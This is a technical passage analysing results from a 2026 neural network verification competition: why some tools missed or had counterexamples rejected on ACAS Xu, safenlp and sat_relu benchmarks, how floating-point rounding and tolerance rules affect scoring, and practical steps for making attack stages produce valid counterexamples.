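SuperSimple missed nine of the 47 unsafe ACAS Xu instances. The table gives the time in seconds that other tools needed on six of them, according to Ladner and colleagues. A dash means the tool gave no answer.

| Instance | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 2.81 | 6.97 | 7.26 | 17.4 |
| 49 | 0.47 | 3.76 | 5.82 | 7.99 | 7.28 | – |
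| 50 | 0.31 | 3.79 | 2.32 | 4.92 | 7.30 | 0.56 |
| 64 | 0.32 | 3.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 7.30 | 0.10 |
| 72 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.44 | 7.39 | 0.16 |
| 182 | 0.37 | 1.53 | 1.78 | 3.48 | 7.95 | – |

α,β-CROWN took less than half a second on each of the six, about as long as on the unsafe instances that SuperSimple did settle. These counterexamples are therefore not hard for every method. n2v's PGD found those for instances 64 and 72 in about 0.05 seconds.

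NNV's running times suggest that the violating regions aren't extremely small either. NNV took between 7.2 and 8.3 seconds on unsafe ACAS Xu instances, including the easy ones, and more than 17 seconds on every instance it proved safe, so it probably found all 47 counterexamples in its initial sampling stage. If so, sampling found nine that SuperSimple's PGD missed, and flat areas, a poor loss or too few restarts explain those misses better than tiny regions do.

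Vibecheck typically needed 1.0 to 1.2 seconds on an unsafe instance, but it took more than 3 seconds on three of the six (instances 49, 50 and 64). Its initial search may have failed on these three, and a later stage may have found the counterexample.

Failed attacks delayed NeuralSAT much more. It took 17.4 seconds on instance 47 and had not solved instances 49 and 182 by the 116-second limit. The delay after a failed attack depends heavily on the verifier, even on networks this small.

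### Attacking smaller regions

Branch and bound can recover some missed counterexamples by attacking the pieces it creates. On the toy f, PGD from a random start on [0, 1] finds a violation with probability 10%. Three halvings produce the piece [0.875, 1], where the probability is 80%. The sigmoid networks in SoundnessBench offer some evidence that this works in practice. α,β-CROWN found four of the 11 hidden counterexamples when it split the inputs and none when it split on neurons, which leaves the input box unchanged. Zhou and colleagues don't report whether an attack or the bounding method found those four.

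## When does a counterexample found by an attack count?

An attack evaluates the network in its own software, usually with 32-bit numbers on a graphics processor. If the margin it finds is very close to zero, another program running the same network on the same input can get a margin with the opposite sign. In the competition, a "sat" answer with an invalid counterexample loses 150 points, as much as a false proof.

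### A margin of minus one millionth

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.00000095 apart. Suppose the correct class scores 12.00000095, the first such number above 12, and the network computes a rival's score by adding 12 and four terms of 0.0000004. The rival's score depends on the order of the additions.

| Calculation | Rival's score | Margin |
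|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 12.0000016 | −0.00000065 |
| 32-bit, small terms added together first | 12.0000019 | −0.00000095 |
| 32-bit, small terms added to 12 one at a time | 12 | +0.00000095 |

In the last row, each small term is less than half the gap between 12 and the next 32-bit number, so the sum rounds back to 12 every time. An attack that uses the first order reports a violation and a checker that uses the second rejects it, even though neither program has a bug. Libraries for different processors split long sums differently, and some round once where others round twice. In a large network, these differences can build up over many layers.

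Rounding can also produce a false violation. If the correct class scored 12.0000019, the exact margin would be +0.0000003, but adding the small terms first would give a tie, which counts as a violation.

Attacks tend to produce such borderline cases because they stop as soon as the margin reaches zero. On the toy f, an attack that takes very small steps might stop at x = 0.9500001, where the margin is −0.000001, even though x = 1 has a margin of −0.5. With some losses, the gradient vanishes at the boundary, so the attack can't use it to go further. DNNF's sum of shortfalls, for example, is 0 once every condition holds.

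### The rules up to 2025

According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier editions of the competition dealt with rounding by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification's constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance.

By 2025, a tool that reported a violation had to supply both the input and the network's output. Some tools left out the output or gave one that differed from the organisers' own calculation. Kaulen and colleagues report that the organisers therefore discarded all submitted outputs. They ran each input through ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks in the standard ONNX format, and judged the result.

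Hardware was still a source of disagreement. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs violated the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore calculated the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a small tolerance. The two rankings differed only in the order of fifth and sixth place. Kaulen and colleagues identify these two tools as NNV and nnenum, so at least one of them must have submitted counterexamples whose validity depended on the tolerance.

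### Why a tolerance on the input causes contradictions

Suppose a specification for the toy f allows x from 0 to 0.94995. The margin is lowest at the upper end, where it is 0.0005, so the property holds and a verifier can prove it.

If the organisers allow inputs to miss the region by 0.0001, an attack can submit x = 0.95005. The margin there is −0.0005, so the organisers would have to accept this counterexample. One tool has then correctly answered "unsat" for the exact region, while another has correctly answered "sat" for the slightly larger region that the tolerance allows. The effect grows with the slope of the network. Here the slope is 10, so moving the input by 0.0001 changes the margin by 0.001.

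### The 2026 rules

In 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs and kept one on outputs. They ran every submitted input on a CPU with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12. Ladner and colleagues describe rules that amount to the following.

| Submitted input | Output in the reference run | Points | Can it overturn another tool's "unsat"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | Violates the property exactly | 10 | Yes |
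| Inside the region | Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | 10 | No |
| Inside the region | Misses a violation by more than 0.0001 | −150 | No |
| Outside the region, even slightly | Any | −150 | No |

(Ladner and colleagues write in one sentence that only exact counterexamples received the regular score, and a little later that those within the tolerance also received full points.)

In the example with scores near 12, the attack would earn 10 points whichever order ONNX Runtime used for the additions, because the tolerance of 0.0001 is about 105 times the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers near 12. But the tolerance is absolute, so it is much looser for a network whose outputs are around 0.001.

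Two contradictory answers can still both earn points. If the lowest margin in the region is 0.00005, a verifier can prove the property and earn 10 points, while an attack earns 10 points for submitting the point with that margin. Unlike with a tolerance on inputs, the attack's answer can't make the verifier lose 150 points.

In rare cases, a correct proof can still lose points, because many verifiers' proofs assume exact real arithmetic while the reference run rounds its results. In the example with an exact margin of +0.0000003, a proof of safety would be mathematically right. But if ONNX Runtime computed a tie, the organisers would accept the input as an exact counterexample and penalise the proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on an input this close to the boundary may depend on numerical details, but argue that fixing the software and the platform at least makes the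 verdict reproducible.

The reference run also used different processors for different tools, because it ran on the CPU of whichever machine each tool's team had chosen. In principle, the same borderline input could therefore pass for one tool and fail for another.

### What errors cost in 2026

The organisers penalised 1,135 answers in the regular track. Their table counts wrong answers and missing counterexamples together. The last column below is an inference from the results.

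| Tool | Penalised answers | Where | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks | Mostly real counterexamples that a bug spoiled |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safenlp, 8 on soundnessbench | Rejected counterexamples on safenlp, unclear on soundnessbench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safenlp, 4 elsewhere | Probably rejected counterexamples on safenlp |
| SuperSimple | 14 | sat_relu | Probably false proofs |
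| ACT | 10 | 7 on dist_shift, 3 on ACAS Xu | Rejected counterexamples on ACAS Xu, unclear on dist_shift |
| SobolBox | 2 | cgan | Probably false "unsat" answers |
| CORA | 1 | sat_relu | Unclear |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | soundnessbench | Unclear |

Agate received no credit for any counterexample. Shriver attributes this partly to the late bug in its counterexample processing, and the counts support that view. On collins_rul_cnn, tllverifybench, dist_shift and cersyve, the number of penalised answers equals the number of known unsafe instances, as one would expect if Agate's attack found every violation and the bug then spoiled the results.

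On safenlp, Agate had 162 correct proofs and 661 penalised answers, for a total of −97,530 points. If all 661 counterexamples had been valid, it would have scored 8,230, the same as SuperSimple.

The bug can't explain all the penalties. On ml4acopf, the organisers penalised 15 of Agate's answers, but α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 instances safe, so at least eight of the 15 concerned properties that hold. The same reasoning gives at least five such answers on cgan and one on nn4sys. A fault in the final processing can spoil a real counterexample, but if Agate reported violations where none exist, it must have had another problem.

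### Rejected counterexamples or false proofs?

Ladner and colleagues list every tool's run time on each instance and mark penalised answers with a red cross, which doesn't show what the tool answered. On a safe instance, the cross must mean that the tool answered "sat" without a valid counterexample, because no tool can have shown that "unsat" was wrong. ACT's three crosses on ACAS Xu are of this kind. On an unsafe instance, the cross can mean either a rejected counterexample or an incorrect "unsat" answer.

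Among the first 346 safenlp instances, NeuralSAT has at least 25 crosses and nnenum at least 16, all on unsafe instances. The table alone therefore doesn't show whether these crosses are false proofs or rejected counterexamples, but other evidence points to rejected counterexamples. SuperSimple's PGD found counterexamples for all of these instances in under 0.4 seconds, so a false proof would mean that the tool missed an easy counterexample and then claimed to have proved the property.

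NeuralSAT's 2025 results also suggest that its 86 penalised answers on safenlp in 2026 were counterexamples that the 2025 check would have accepted, rather than false proofs. Both competition reports list the same version of its code, but it received credit for 1,055 counterexamples in the regular track in 2025 and 967 on the same 16 benchmarks in 2026, a drop of 88. If the 86 answers were false proofs, the same code would probably have made similar errors in 2025, and its count that year would have been lower too. The stricter 2026 check may have rejected the counterexamples because, for instance, they lay a rounding error outside the input region. The closeness of the two figures may be partly a coincidence, since some of the instances changed between the two years.

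The nnenum team submitted different code in 2026, so the same comparison isn't possible. But nnenum solves linear programs, whose solutions usually lie at corners of the allowed set. A counterexample found this way is likely to have some inputs exactly at their limits, where a small rounding error can push them outside the allowed range.

NeuralSAT would probably have finished third without the 86 penalties. If it had answered "unknown" on those instances, its score for safenlp would have been 89.2 instead of 0, and its total 1,814.7, just ahead of PyRAT's 1,813.6.

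### Why SuperSimple's penalties look like false proofs

Rejected counterexamples are a less convincing explanation for SuperSimple's 14 penalties on sat_relu. In every counterexample there, each input is 0 or 1, which 32-bit numbers represent exactly. PGD reaches these values by clipping, so the input should pass the exact check. Small rounding errors in the outputs should fall within the tolerance of 0.0001.

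The bounding stage is a more likely source of the errors. If every input to the network constructed earlier is 0.5, each three-variable clause passes −0.5 to its ReLU, which returns 0, so the first output is 1, as a counterexample requires. The second output is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs. When x ranges from 0 to 1, CROWN's linear upper bound on ReLU(2x − 1) is x. The lower bound on each term is therefore x − x = 0, which CROWN can't distinguish from the value at a real counterexample.

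This happens whether or not the formula has a solution. α-CROWN has the same difficulty, because it adjusts only the lower bounds on the ReLUs. Neither method can prove any of these instances safe in exact arithmetic. Yet SuperSimple, which has no other proof method, correctly returned "unsat" on 31 of the 50 safe ones.

Rounding could explain this. If a bound that should be 0 comes out as 0.00000003, a program that accepts any positive bound will report a proof. The 31 correct answers would then be luck, and the same error would produce false proofs on unsafe instances where PGD had failed. In that case, SuperSimple's attack missed 16 of the 50 unsafe instances rather than two. Ladner and colleagues don't give the benchmark's exact weights, so this explanation is an inference.

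### How an attack stage can avoid rejected counterexamples

1. **Aim past the boundary.** The attack can keep stepping until the margin reaches, say, −0.001, ten times the competition's tolerance. This usually takes only a few more steps. Some unsafe instances have no point with a margin that low, so the attack should also save the best violation it has found. A loss that becomes flat at zero needs an adjustment, such as requiring each condition to hold by an extra 0.001.
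2. **Clip to limits that the number format can represent.** The 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. If a specification sets an upper limit of 0.1, an attack that clips to this number can end up outside the region. It should round upper limits down and lower limits up, which gives 0.099999994 here. An attack that searches a rescaled region, as DNNF does, should clip again after converting the point back, because the conversion can introduce another rounding error.
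3. **Save enough digits.** An input of 0.1234567 becomes 0.123457 when a program prints six decimal places. If the upper limit is 0.1234567, the saved point is outside the region. Nine significant digits are enough to recover any 32-bit number exactly.
4. **Re-check before stopping.** The verifier should read the saved counterexample back, compare it with the original limits and run it through the reference version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the check fails, it can continue the attack or start the proof stage.

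The last step takes little more than one ordinary evaluation of the network, whereas one rejected counterexample cancels the points from 15 valid ones.

The check can also show that the input is inside the region but its output falls short of violating the property by less than 0.0001. In the 2026 competition, submitting that input would earn 10 points. A user who wants to know whether the network is safe should treat the instance as undecided and let the proof stage run.
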